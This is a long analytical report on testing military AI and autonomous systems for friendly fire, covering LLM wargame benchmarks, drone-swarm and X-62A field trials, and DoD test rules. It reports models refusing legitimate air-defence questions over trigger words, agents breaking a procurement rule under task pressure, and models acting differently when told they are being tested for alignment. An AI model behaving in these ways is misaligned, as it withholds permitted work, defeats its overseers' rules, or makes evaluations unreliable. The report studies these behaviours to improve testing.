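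The published instructions also contain no rules of engagement. They tell each model to pursue its country's objectives and to treat its decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives. A model that bombed a hospital therefore violated international law but did not disobey an order. The study measures what models do without such rules, which is useful to know, but it does not test whether they would follow them.

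A few changes would turn the design into a friendly-fire test. The instructions could require two independent reports before any strike. The list could include an attack on "the column at the bridge, which one drone reported as hostile 15 minutes ago", and in some runs the column would be friendly. Testers would count the friendly columns attacked and the enemy columns spared, then repeat the runs without the two-report rule to measure its effect.

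### Tests with a stated rule

Several studies from 2026 test whether models know or follow rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on US documents on the law of war, ROE and military ethics. Some concern positive identification, and others concern weapons control status, the standing order on how freely air defenders may fire. Average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among the three answers. A few models refused questions about weapons control status, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety training. A model that refused in this way while commanding an air defence battery could let an enemy missile through.

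Language models can answer questions about a rule correctly and still fail to recognise when it applies. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to plan for 136 written scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The plans respected between 31 per cent of the legal constraints (Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop) and 92 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6). Models that failed to recognise more of the constraints also violated more of them, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to this failure. A Llama 4 model scored 94 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, while a Llama 4 model in *WARBENCH* respected 76 per cent of the constraints. The tests cover different rules, so the gap is only suggestive.

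Li and colleagues used three language models to mark the plans against checklists written by military lawyers. All three were also among the nine models being tested, so they were partly marking their own work. In a check on 27 scenarios, they agreed with human experts 85 to 93 per cent of the time.

The results most relevant to friendly fire came from tests with missing or conflicting information. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for decision quality, at 0.84 out of 1. Its score fell to 0.74 when Li and colleagues removed 40 per cent of the scenario, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40 per cent of the facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. The models tended to choose one report arbitrarily and ignore the contradiction. If one source calls a column hostile and another calls it friendly, a model that behaves this way will attack some friendly columns despite having the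 correct report. *WARBENCH* scores models on protecting friendly forces, but it does not count attacks on them.

Rules are also harder to follow when they get in the way of the task. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined agents choosing suppliers for a company under a rule to use certified ones, which could cost more. Some agents worked around the rule when under pressure to complete the task. A model ordered to save a bridge might similarly treat the wait for a second identification as an obstacle. Buying supplies is very different from air defence, so this is only an analogy, but testers could check it by running the same encounter with and without a sentence saying that the bridge must not fall.

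*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) examines a setup closer to a commander directing several machines under written rules. Its models turned ten mission requests into commands for networked battlefield devices. Some commands did what the user asked but broke the operating policy, such as its coverage requirements. The small model Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten requests, but this is weak evidence because a model that fails on a quarter of all requests would still pass ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

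### What a written test leaves out

Testers can use written scenarios to examine judgement that would be hard to program. In the earlier bridge example, jamming caused both of the indications that led the battery to fire. Testers could give a language model the same report and check whether its answer links both indications to the jamming. They could then leave out the jamming, change the order of the facts or stress the importance of the bridge, and run thousands of versions cheaply.

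In a written scenario, the testers have to supply the facts. A sentence saying that the transponder did not reply does not show how often transponders fail. The scenario shows that the interceptor's path crosses a friendly corridor only if someone has worked that out and included it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that language models are well suited to combining sensor data because they can redirect sensors and judge which ones to trust. The model's choices would then determine which evidence it receives. A model that stopped consulting a radar after one false alarm might never receive the radar's correct report on a friendly aircraft, and a fixed written scenario could not reveal this failure.

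Timing is also missing, because Drinkall's models decide once per simulated day and it makes no difference how long they take. On a gaming laptop, the three small models in *WARBENCH* took 27 to 31 seconds on average to write a decision, while the battery at the bridge had 20 seconds. Compressing the models to use less memory cut the time to between 17 and 20 seconds, but the share of legal constraints that Llama 3.2 3B respected fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. Shorter answers or faster hardware would also save time. Still, a test that pauses the battle while the model writes would hide the delay and might lead testers to approve a version too slow to use.

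Testers can find some of the problems in a language model's plan by running it in a detailed simulation. This could reveal that two friendly units would be in the same place at the same time, which the written plan might not show. *IFPV* (2026) has several language-model agents plan an operation and then checks the plan in such a simulation. It criticises many earlier systems for concentrating on strategy and narrative while neglecting movement and weapons. The simulation's clock would also have to keep running while the models decide, so that the test includes the delay. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) calls for broader tests of military targeting that cover the operators, interfaces, command structure and pace of operations as well as the model.

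### Wording, scrutiny and replacement

Small changes in the text can alter a model's behaviour. Drinkall changed only the name of the region, yet Gemini chose 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. The region had no clear effect on civilian strikes. He did not test other wording changes, such as describing the same country differently. For a friendly-fire test, officers should write each order in several equivalent ways, because a result that holds for only one wording is weak evidence of what the model will do when an officer phrases the order differently.

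Models also answer differently when told that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios combined high or low values of five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." This lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average was lower.

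The sentence also changed which facts affected the models most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 once it was included. This happened mainly because the chance of success lost influence, as there was only weak evidence that civilian victims gained any. A model could therefore pass a friendly-fire test by giving less weight to the mission than it would in war.

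Chupilkin's sentence is unusually direct, and he points out that the result does not show deception. It also does not show how models behave when they work out that they are in a test. Simulations often contain clues that they are not real. Drinkall's instructions mention "simulated resources" and tell the models to act as if the consequences were real. This wording may have made the models more careful, as in Chupilkin's experiment, or less careful because nobody could get hurt. Testers can measure the effect by running the same encounter with and without such clues, although removing every clue from a simulated war may be impossible.

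Models also change faster than researchers can test them. Li and colleagues tested nine models in January and February 2026, a few months after Drinkall's study appeared, and included none of the three he had tested. Only two of Li's nine model lines, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, are among the 20 that Chupilkin tested later that year. Chupilkin also says companies can change a model without notice or a new name, so he recorded the exact version and provider for every answer.

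Replacing the model can change a simulated commander's behaviour more than any change to its orders. In Drinkall's simulation, switching from Gemini to Llama nearly quadrupled the number of civilian strikes. If a force tests a model in 30 simulated operations and sees no friendly fire, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent per operation, by the rule of three. If the supplier then updates the model, that limit no longer applies and the force has to run the tests again.

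## Where simulated results have been compared with field trials

Testers can run the same mission in simulation and in the field to find out how far the simulated results carry over to real machines. OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), let researchers do this with dozens of vehicles at once. DARPA wanted teams to send up to 250 drones and ground robots through a mock town. The vehicles did not shoot at one another, but they often blocked one another, which group tests should also check for.

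### Drones in one another's way

*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) examines the swarm of CCAST, one of the programme's two main teams. One person commanded all 139 small multi-rotor drones and 44 ground robots. The drones found their positions by GPS, which could be wrong by up to 5 metres, and DARPA deliberately kept the launch area small. After take-off, each drone climbed to a random height and looked for a clear route to the building it had to inspect. If another vehicle was in the way, the drone hovered and tried again, draining a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

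Before the final exercise, the researchers simulated 1,600 missions of 60 drones each at two training sites, varying the spacing between parked drones and the number of waves in which they took off. The number of blocks was a misleading measure, and total time blocked was a better one. At Fort Campbell, the site of the final exercise, parking the drones 2 metres apart produced the fewest blocks but some of the longest delays. Drones stuck over the launch area never got far enough to block other drones elsewhere. A friendly-fire study could be misleading in the same way if it counted wrongful shots in a battle where most of the armed drones never reached the fighting.

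The best number of waves depended on the plan. For one set of 12 buildings at the other site, delays were shortest with two waves and grew with any more. For a second set of 12 in the same town, delays kept falling up to three waves, although the researchers saw no major difference between the sets. So testers can't assume that a launch plan that works for one mission will work for a similar one.

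### One real shift and twenty simulated ones

In several shifts of the final exercise, in November 2021, both teams flew their swarms over the site at the same time. This is close to the situation that worries planners, in which machines from different developers share a small space. Brown and Adams could not analyse those shifts because the teams had shared their vehicles' positions, which left the two swarms mixed together in CCAST's logs and hard to separate. Nobody had announced the joint flights beforehand, so the CCAST team had not adjusted its logs. Recording each vehicle's owner in every entry would have made the swarms easy to tell apart.

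For the comparison, the researchers chose the shift of 16 November rather than one disrupted by high winds. The team placed 81 drones and 10 ground robots in the launch area that day and sent out 74 of them, many more than once. The logs were consistent because the mobile network that carried their messages did not fail, but for the same reason the comparison could not test how well the simulation handles lost communications.

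The researchers reran the mission using the saved plan, but removed the ground robots and placed simulated drones where the real ones had stood, according to field notes. They simulated the first hour 20 times. All the simulated drones handled the same way, although the real swarm contained several types. The simulation also left out the hazards DARPA had placed in the town and the orders the commander gave after the mission began.

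| | Field shift | Simulation, mean of 20 runs | Standard deviation of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New blocks at the start of the mission | 31 | 38 | 9.4 |
| Blocks lasting up to 30 seconds | 195 | 203 | 23.6 |
| Blocks lasting 30 to 60 seconds | 46 | 17 | 3.2 |

In both the field and the simulation, very few blocks lasted more than a minute. The researchers report a correlation between the two of 0.82 for when blocks occurred and 0.996 for how long they lasted. The researchers conclude that planners can use the simulator to choose spacing and waves.

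That seems a fair use of it, but the correlation of 0.996 is weaker evidence than it looks. Most blocks were short in both the simulation and the field trial, and one very large category can push a correlation close to 1 even when the smaller categories disagree. Here, the real swarm had 2.7 times as many blocks of 30 to 60 seconds as the average simulated run, a gap of about nine standard deviations. A planner who relied on the simulation would underestimate how much flying time the swarm loses to these delays.

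The drones also blocked one another in different places. The simulated drones often did so near a building in one corner of the town, but the real ones never did, so the simulation would have misled a planner about where friendly drones might collide. DARPA had fortified that building heavily, and its hazards (printed tags that stood for things like bombs or enemy fighters) "neutralised" the real drones, which flew home before they could crowd together. The commander also spent much of the time between the fifth and fifteenth minutes moving blocked drones to new heights, cancelling tasks and assigning others, which spread the blocks over more of the town.

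After the event, the researchers also gave the simulator the actual plan and launch positions. Their earlier runs had assumed a roughly square launch area in a car park, but DARPA gave them three long strips. Reproducing a known mission is easier than predicting one, and a single shift can't show how much real missions vary. The exercise also didn't test whether a drone could tell a friendly vehicle from an enemy one, because it used printed tags, which are much easier to identify than a tank under a camouflage net.

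### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) began in 2019 and trained software agents to fly dogfights. In August 2020 one of them beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The programme then moved its agents to the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. Agents from four developers flew the aircraft against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not specify.

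According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the X-62A then flew against a real opponent, a crewed F-16. It started with defensive manoeuvres before attempting head-on attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots could switch off the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

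The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, which DefenseScoop (2024) dates to between December 2022 and September 2023. Neither account gives the reasons for the changes, so the total cannot be used to measure how inaccurate the simulation was. Some changes may have corrected faults that appeared only in flight, and others may have added features the team had always planned.

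Shield AI, one of the developers, acknowledges in *Autonomy for the World* that simulation and flight did not match exactly. Its agent closed on the other aircraft too aggressively to get a good gun shot, so the company changed the agent's training. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) quotes an official from a related Air Force programme who called it critical to fly the agents to check how the simulator and the aircraft differed. The team could revise an agent and fly it again within hours.

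Changing the software quickly helps developers but makes it harder to use the flights as evidence of safety. Even if all 21 flights had included a dogfight and used identical software, a record with no interventions would still be compatible with a true intervention rate of about 13 per cent per flight. Because the software kept changing, there is even less evidence that the later versions were safe.

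In *Developing the Human Machine Teaming (HMT) Ecosystem*, MacAllister, Nicolas and colleagues (2023) argue that ACE and similar projects concentrated on basic research and had not yet dealt thoroughly with networks or other vendors' systems. The paper, written by engineers from Lockheed Martin, General Atomics and EpiSci and an Air Force test commander, reports no flight results of its own. MacAllister and colleagues also warn about overfitting, in which an agent learns quirks of the simulator that do not exist in the air. One remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions during training so that the agent cannot depend on any one version of them. They also suggest adding artificial disturbances to simulations to make an agent fail.

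MacAllister and colleagues propose analysing the results by asking mainly whether Blue wins and, if not, why. Like the scoring in Gaertner's drone battles, this approach would miss friendly fire whenever Blue won.

The early X-62A trials could not have revealed much about mistaken identity. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft did not yet use real-world sensors or face jamming-type conditions or uncooperative opponents. Without a sensor, an agent must get the opponent's position from another source, so the trials could not test whether it would misread a radar or infrared image.

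A later campaign, Have Heat, filled part of that gap. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports that an agent used live data from an infrared search pod to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. These intercepts tested whether the agent could find and follow an aircraft. To test combat identification, the Air Force would have to fly a second aircraft that the agent must leave alone, and sometimes give the agent the wrong label for it.

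### Bombs that chose targets and hit somewhere else

The Air Force's Golden Horde programme fitted small guided bombs with radios and software so they could share information and divide up targets in flight. A mission planner loaded rules of engagement and a list of approved behaviours, called plays, before take-off. The bombs could select from these plays when set conditions arose, but could not create new ones.

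On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two of these bombs in the programme's first flight test. AFRL says that they communicated with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their rules of engagement ranked other targets above the jammer, and together the bombs identified the two highest-priority ones. But the weapon software had been loaded improperly, so the commands giving the new target positions never reached the navigation system, and the bombs hit a preset fail-safe location.

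A simulation of the decision software alone would have shown the bombs choosing the right targets, as they did in the air, but it would have missed the fault, which lay in the connection between that software and the navigation system. The Georgia Tech Research Institute supplied the processor and algorithms, and Boeing integrated the new equipment into its existing bomb (AFRL, 2021). Engineers can test such a connection with hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which the weapon's real electronics run while a computer simulates the flight. They would need to check that a target change reaches the navigation system, and then confirm that the bombs on the aircraft carry the same software as the ones they tested.

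Neither bomb received its new target, so this was a common-cause error, and a similar one could lead to friendly fire. If planners chose an empty crossroads as the fail-safe location and a friendly convoy stopped there an hour later, any bombs that did not receive their new targets would hit the convoy, even though their software had identified every target correctly. A simulation would have to include both the fault and the convoy's movement to reveal this.

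The team corrected the software, checked it in hardware-in-the-loop simulations, and dropped four bombs on 19 February 2021. The bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times. In the last test, on 25 May, two F-16s released six bombs, and a ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target in flight (AFRL, 2021). Such a link could let a commander steer bombs away from friendly troops who have moved. It could also send all six bombs a wrong position at once, so testers should also send some mistaken updates.

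The laboratory had not yet built the Colosseum, the programme's own simulation environment, when the December fault occurred, so the Colosseum could not have caught it. The laboratory announced the Colosseum as the programme's new direction after the second drop, when it also cancelled plans to fly the bombs together with collaborative decoys. Johns Hopkins APL, a university research laboratory, built the first digital prototype for a competition among developers in December 2021. The wider plan was to move from digital models to real electronics, and then to surrogate drones that could fly a weapon's algorithms without being destroyed. AFCEA, a defence communications association, quotes the Air Force's munitions research director calling this a build-up approach. The Colosseum gave the programme a better place to test combinations of weapons, but the cancelled flights would have let it compare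 a simulated combination with a real one.

### Mixed groups in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled and another from a rival manufacturer ran into its side and over its deck. Press reports that August, based on video and unnamed sources, blamed both software failures and human error. These reports are not an official finding, so the cause is less certain than the fault in the Golden Horde bombs.

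If those reports are right, testers could look for the same weakness quite cheaply in simulation by stopping one boat without warning and checking whether the others avoid it. The example is relevant to friendly fire because a stalled boat may also stop answering messages, and armed boats could have rules for dealing with an unknown vessel that blocks their way.

In Project Sandhills 2.0, at Fort Bragg in August 2026, US Army soldiers tried out autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, mine detectors, drone swarms and counter-drone tools for getting troops through obstacles. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, reports that a human had to authorise the effector on a counter-drone turret. Friendly drones near such a turret could easily be mistaken for targets, and the *Gettysburg* shootdown shows that a human decision to fire does not always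 prevent this. Testers could measure the danger without any shooting by logging each friendly drone that the turret's software marked as a target and how long the operator took to reject it.

The Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme, which is developing autonomous drone swarms, has selected 27 companies. Much of the public information about its trials comes from one of them, Auterion. RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet summarising a Bloomberg report, describes a company demonstration on a Maryland farm. An operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned a different part of it to each of five small drones. The drones, carrying chalk instead of explosives, flew to the tank by themselves and struck it one after another. In earlier programme trials at a National Guard base in Florida, Auterion's drones made a coordinated attack on three inflatable tanks.

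Auterion's chief executive also claims that drones using its technology have made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, hundreds of them with automatic target recognition. An error rate can't be calculated from that count, because it leaves out how many drones missed or attacked the wrong thing. The Maryland demonstration is also weak evidence about identification, because the operator had already chosen the only tank. In a harder trial, testers would place a friendly tank of similar shape nearby, jam the drones after the operator chose a target, and count the chalk marks on each vehicle. The chief executive says a person currently has to confirm any target the AI selects, so testers should also record what that person could see when confirming.

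### Real vehicles with simulated neighbours

Using chalk makes a mistaken strike harmless, but this doesn't work for missiles or fast jets. Live-virtual-constructive testing, which falls between full simulation and live fire, can be used instead. A real aircraft sends its position to a computer, which simulates other aircraft and missiles around it and sends back what the real aircraft would detect. The onboard software reacts to this data, and the real aircraft manoeuvres in response. If it fires, the computer simulates the shot, so a mistaken shot harms nobody.

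In a 2025 project called Have Remy, the Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents to dodge missiles in simplified, randomised simulations and moved the best ones up to more detailed versions. According to Aerospace America, at least five agents then flew the X-62A in about half a dozen flights. The crew chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and the agent flew until it escaped the simulated missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit.

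The agents mostly flew as expected, but sometimes manoeuvred in ways that fighter pilots did not recognise as missile evasion. One turned left by banking right and pushing the nose over, which left the crew floating in their seats. This may have been a good way to avoid a missile, but a friendly crew or program that infers intent from flight path could mistake an aircraft moving in such an unfamiliar way for a hostile one. Testers could feed recordings of these manoeuvres to an air-defence battery's software to see how it labels them.

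The participants agreed that the agents' skills had carried over from simulation to flight. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points and says that its engineers could recreate the flight behaviour in the simulator. This is a useful check, but it is the maker's own assessment. It would be stronger if the engineers recorded their predictions before each flight and published how the flight results differed from them.

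The same method could test the drone and the air-defence battery from the earlier example. The real drone would fly past the real battery, whose launchers would be disconnected. Testers would switch off the drone's transponder or delay the command software's answer, while the computer added simulated enemy missiles to keep the battery busy. If the battery issued a command to fire at the drone, the computer would record a shootdown and the drone would fly home. This would test both manufacturers' actual software and the real radio link between the two systems.

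MacAllister and colleagues describe a test-range system in which a ground station matches shots to targets and validates the outcomes, partly because aircraft at different levels of secrecy cannot share all their data directly. For a friendly-fire trial, the station must be able to match a shot to a friendly aircraft. Otherwise the trial would rule out friendly fire in advance, as Munoz's and Gaertner's simulations did.

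CCAST's system treated real and virtual drones alike when it assigned tasks, but in the OFFSET exercise the real and virtual drones did not block each other. A trial with ten real drones and ninety virtual ones would therefore have shown the congestion of only ten. Programmers can make the real drones avoid virtual ones, but then delays in the data link can cause position errors. If two aircraft are closing at 1,200 miles an hour and the position data arrive a fifth of a second late, the computer's figure for the distance between them is wrong by about 107 metres.

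Safety limits cut short some of the most informative runs. When a crew takes over because an agent is about to break a limit, nobody finds out whether the agent would have recovered. Discarding that run will make the agent look safer than it is. Such runs need their own category, and engineers can continue them in simulation from the moment the crew took control.

Flight testing is also slow. Have Remy completed roughly 17 test points per flight. At that rate, the 3,000 failure-free runs needed to show that a failure is rarer than about 1 in 1,000 would take around 180 flights, with no changes to the software. It makes more sense to use flights to measure things like message delays and tracking errors, then use those measurements in a simulation that can run thousands of times.

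### What kind of gap each trial exposed

Sorting the differences between simulated and field results by cause shows where a better simulation would help. The enemy's choices, such as which building to fortify, count here as human behaviour.

| Kind of gap | What the trials revealed | What they left largely untested |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The X-62A's flights differed somewhat from simulation, and CCAST's simulated drones ignored differences in handling between types | Flight beyond the point where a safety pilot takes over |
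| Sensing | Agents on the X-62A long flew without real sensors, then followed one real jet by infrared | Telling friendly vehicles from similar enemy ones |
| Communications | Golden Horde's radio network worked with six bombs and a ground station | Lost or jammed links between vehicles |
| Software integration | Improperly loaded software cut off the Golden Horde bombs' decisions from their navigation | Different developers' armed systems working in the same space |
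| Human behaviour | The OFFSET commander's orders and the hazards in the town changed where drones blocked one another | Crews deciding under pressure whether to trust a machine's label |

The remedy depends on why the simulation and the trial differed. Engineers can correct a physics model with flight data, but a better physics model would not have helped the Golden Horde bombs. To narrow the gap in the OFFSET comparison that comes from human command, the researchers would need to have a commander direct the simulated swarm and add hazards that remove drones during the mission. They acknowledge that a full account of congestion would require simulated adversaries, which were beyond the programme's scope.

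Some faults belong in two rows. The Golden Horde failure was a software fault, but it may also have been a human one, since the Air Force did not say in its account how the improper software load got into the bombs. If the mistake was in the code, hardware-in-the-loop tests should catch it. If a technician installed the wrong version after those tests, only a check of the bombs on the aircraft would have caught it.

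## What official rules demand of simulation evidence

US testers may use simulated results where a live test would be too dangerous or too large, under conditions that the Department of Defense (DoD) set out in two manuals in December 2024. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers the simulations that supply official results in operational and live-fire tests, including tests of ordinary weapons. Neither manual's requirements mention friendly fire, so testers have to apply more general rules to it.

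Some of those rules come close to requiring that systems be tested together. The AI manual requires testers to evaluate safety, including mistakes that could harm "users, equipment, or other systems", and to measure how often a system performs tasks it was not meant to perform. They must also describe emergent behaviour, meaning unexpected behaviour that nobody programmed, but the manual defines this as behaviour arising from interactions among the components of an AI system. The two loitering munitions in Wallin's scenario are separate systems from separate manufacturers. On a narrow reading, each maker could meet the requirement by studying every interaction inside its own munition, without testing it beside the other.

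The AI manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a score, until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not cover drones that learn tactics in simulated battles, or language models like those Scout AI used to control its vehicles. The exclusion is understandable if nobody yet knows how to test these systems well, but it leaves some of the least predictable machines with the fewest specific rules. The simulation manual has no such exclusion.

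The AI manual requires testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see and that includes conditions unlike those in training. This rule would be especially useful in testing for friendly fire. The same precaution makes sense for encounters between systems, because developers who know which airspace plan the testers will use can adjust a drone until it behaves well under that plan and no other.

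### How a simulation becomes acceptable evidence

Under the simulation manual, an authority accredits a model only for a stated use. For operational tests, that authority is the military's designated operational test agency. Testers must review even a previously validated model before using it for a new purpose, because a model that correctly predicts how far away a battery's radar can detect an aircraft may be useless for predicting whether the battery will shoot at it.

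The agency must set its acceptability criteria at the beginning, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. A team that saw the results first could choose a standard its model happened to meet. The manual gives no numerical limits, so the agency has to decide how rare a wrongful shot must be. The plan for verification and validation then lists the measurements testers will compare and the conditions they will vary. It must also list any conditions they will hold fixed that could affect the result. For example, if every friendly transponder in the simulation always works, the plan should include that fact.

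Testers then compare the simulation with live data. They have to match the live and simulated conditions as closely as they can, and calculate beforehand how many trials they need. They may not validate a model with the same data that engineers used to build or adjust it, because a good match would then prove little.

Simulation is most useful where live tests are impossible, which is also where live data are scarcest. The manual offers partial remedies, such as checking how strongly the results depend on each assumption, comparing the model with a more detailed one, or asking experts to review it. Testers can also validate each part of a model separately, as long as they validate the connections too, since a faulty connection caused the Golden Horde bombs to miss their chosen targets. If too much evidence is missing, the agency may be unable to accredit the model for those conditions.

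For friendly fire, the gap is smaller than it appears. Testers can fly a real aircraft past a battery whose launchers are disconnected, as suggested earlier for the drone at the bridge, and compare the simulation with real behavior at every step up to the command to fire. Only data on the missile's flight and the damage it causes must come from other tests.

Testers must then estimate both statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as they add runs, and systematic uncertainty, which comes from a constant error and does not shrink. Leaving mud and smoke out of the test images, as in the earlier classifier example, causes systematic uncertainty.

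Programmes overseen by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, must have their simulation models accredited before the "runs for record", whose results count officially, unless DOT&E grants a waiver. The final report must state the model's assumptions, limitations, uncertainty and supporting live data.

The manual's rules for "systems of systems" matter most for groups. A combination of two accredited models is not automatically accredited, because the models may rest on different assumptions. One drone model might measure height from sea level and another from the ground. Over a plateau 600 metres high, two drones about to collide would appear to be 600 metres apart. Testers must check for such mismatches and follow the whole sequence of outside events, operators' actions and automated responses. Done properly, this would expose the chain of jamming, missing replies and late answers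 that led to the surveillance drone's destruction in the bridge example.

These duties apply to programmes in a system-of-systems configuration. If two drones are bought separately and a commander first uses them together in the field, it is much less clear who should have tested them together.

### Unintended engagements

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, addresses wrongful attacks more directly. It applies to semi-autonomous weapons and to those that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which would presumably include an attack on a friendly drone. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

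The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems reprints the directive's testing rules. They require realistic tests, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", and further tests when a software change creates a new operating state. Once a weapon is fielded, its owner must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. The arrival of another manufacturer's armed drone in the same airspace is arguably such a change, though the rules do not name it.

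The guidebook is advisory, but it goes further on groups of systems. It recommends simulating several autonomous systems together with their human operators, using the systems' actual software where practical. It also warns that integration tests, which check whether components or systems work together, are necessary but cannot find every emergent behaviour. For the AI models, it refers readers to a companion guidebook on AI-enabled systems, dated February 2025.

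The guidebook suggests that a team first run large batches of simple simulations to find where the system starts to fail, then use its few realistic tests to examine those conditions. If the results disagree, the team corrects the simple simulation and repeats the earlier runs. The guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement.

Two practical obstacles could undermine this method. A manufacturer may not have to hand over its software unless the contract requires it. Some decision software also works properly only in real time, so running 30,000 ten-minute encounters on one machine would take nearly seven months.

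### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Under the simulation manual, DOT&E approves the simulation strategies of programmes it oversees, reviews their validation plans and independently analyses the results. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that a May 2025 memorandum cut the office's staff by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. If the workload stayed the same, each remaining employee would have nearly four times as much to do. The cuts reduced the office's capacity for this work, but the percentages do not show how many reviews it has shortened or dropped.

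The defense secretary's AI strategy of January 2026 added pressure to move faster by calling for an "AI-first" fighting force. A strategy does not by itself cancel a testing requirement, but it can affect which delays senior officials will accept. The Pentagon has also abolished its slow formal process for deciding what new weapons must do. Steckler warns that without minimum standards, companies may not know what to build, and that reorganising purchasing offices does not ensure that Army, Navy and Air Force systems can fight together.

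Directive 3000.09 survived these changes at least until August 2026, when Steckler described it as one of the few Biden-era AI policies still in place. But the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The law firm Crowell's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* adds that the memorandum requires tests of AI systems for security and reliability. Drones that meet both requirements could still attack each other. Testers should check for newer versions before relying on the 2023 text of the directive or on the two manuals, which predate the cuts.

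Military doctrine may also be moving towards less human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that envisages AI starting actions while people monitor them, and a possible need for completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Testers can cover both possibilities by running each encounter twice, once with an operator who can stop a shot and once without.

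Other changes affect who could order a joint test. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that the defense secretary created a single manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. That manager could presumably require attack drones and the weapons that shoot down drones to be tested together, whereas separate offices would have to negotiate this. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in December the Pentagon set deadlines for establishing a new command for autonomous warfare. If these steps put more armed systems into the same airspace sooner, the need for joint tests may grow, and testers will have less time to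 run them.

### The argument over speed

In a war for national survival, a delay in fielding a weapon can be as deadly as fielding it too early. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives good reasons for impatience with testing. He cites RAND figures that put testing at 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons. The Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew about a year after the contract award but needed another six years of development and assessment before it was cleared for operations. The Navy decided in 2024 to give it up.

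Ukraine's approach contrasts most sharply with the American rules. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, but it has since cut that to as little as two weeks. Its drones are cheap and plentiful enough to abandon if they fail. One soldier told Steckler that his side did not worry about fielding bad technology because it stopped using whatever went wrong.

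That works well when a failure is obvious and only the drone is lost. A friendly-fire fault can be too rare to show up in a short trial, as in the Patriot illustration, and the victims may belong to another unit. If one drone flight in 10,000 ended in an attack on friendly troops, the 9,000 or so drones that Ukraine reportedly uses each day would produce roughly one such attack daily. Most Ukrainian drones still depend on human pilots, so this is not an estimate of what happens there. Steckler does report that friendly fire and radio interference are common on the crowded front line.

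Haste has also produced weapons that did not work well. Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field drones quickly, delivered Switchblade attack drones that performed poorly in Ukraine because early tests had not prepared them for the jamming there. Tests that leave out jamming could also miss the risk of friendly fire like the shootdown at the bridge. Two former directors of the test office warned that the 2025 cuts could leave troops with new weapons that fail when they are most needed.

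Better evidence might even speed up adoption. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a US warship captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training, but convincing test results might also have reassured the captain.

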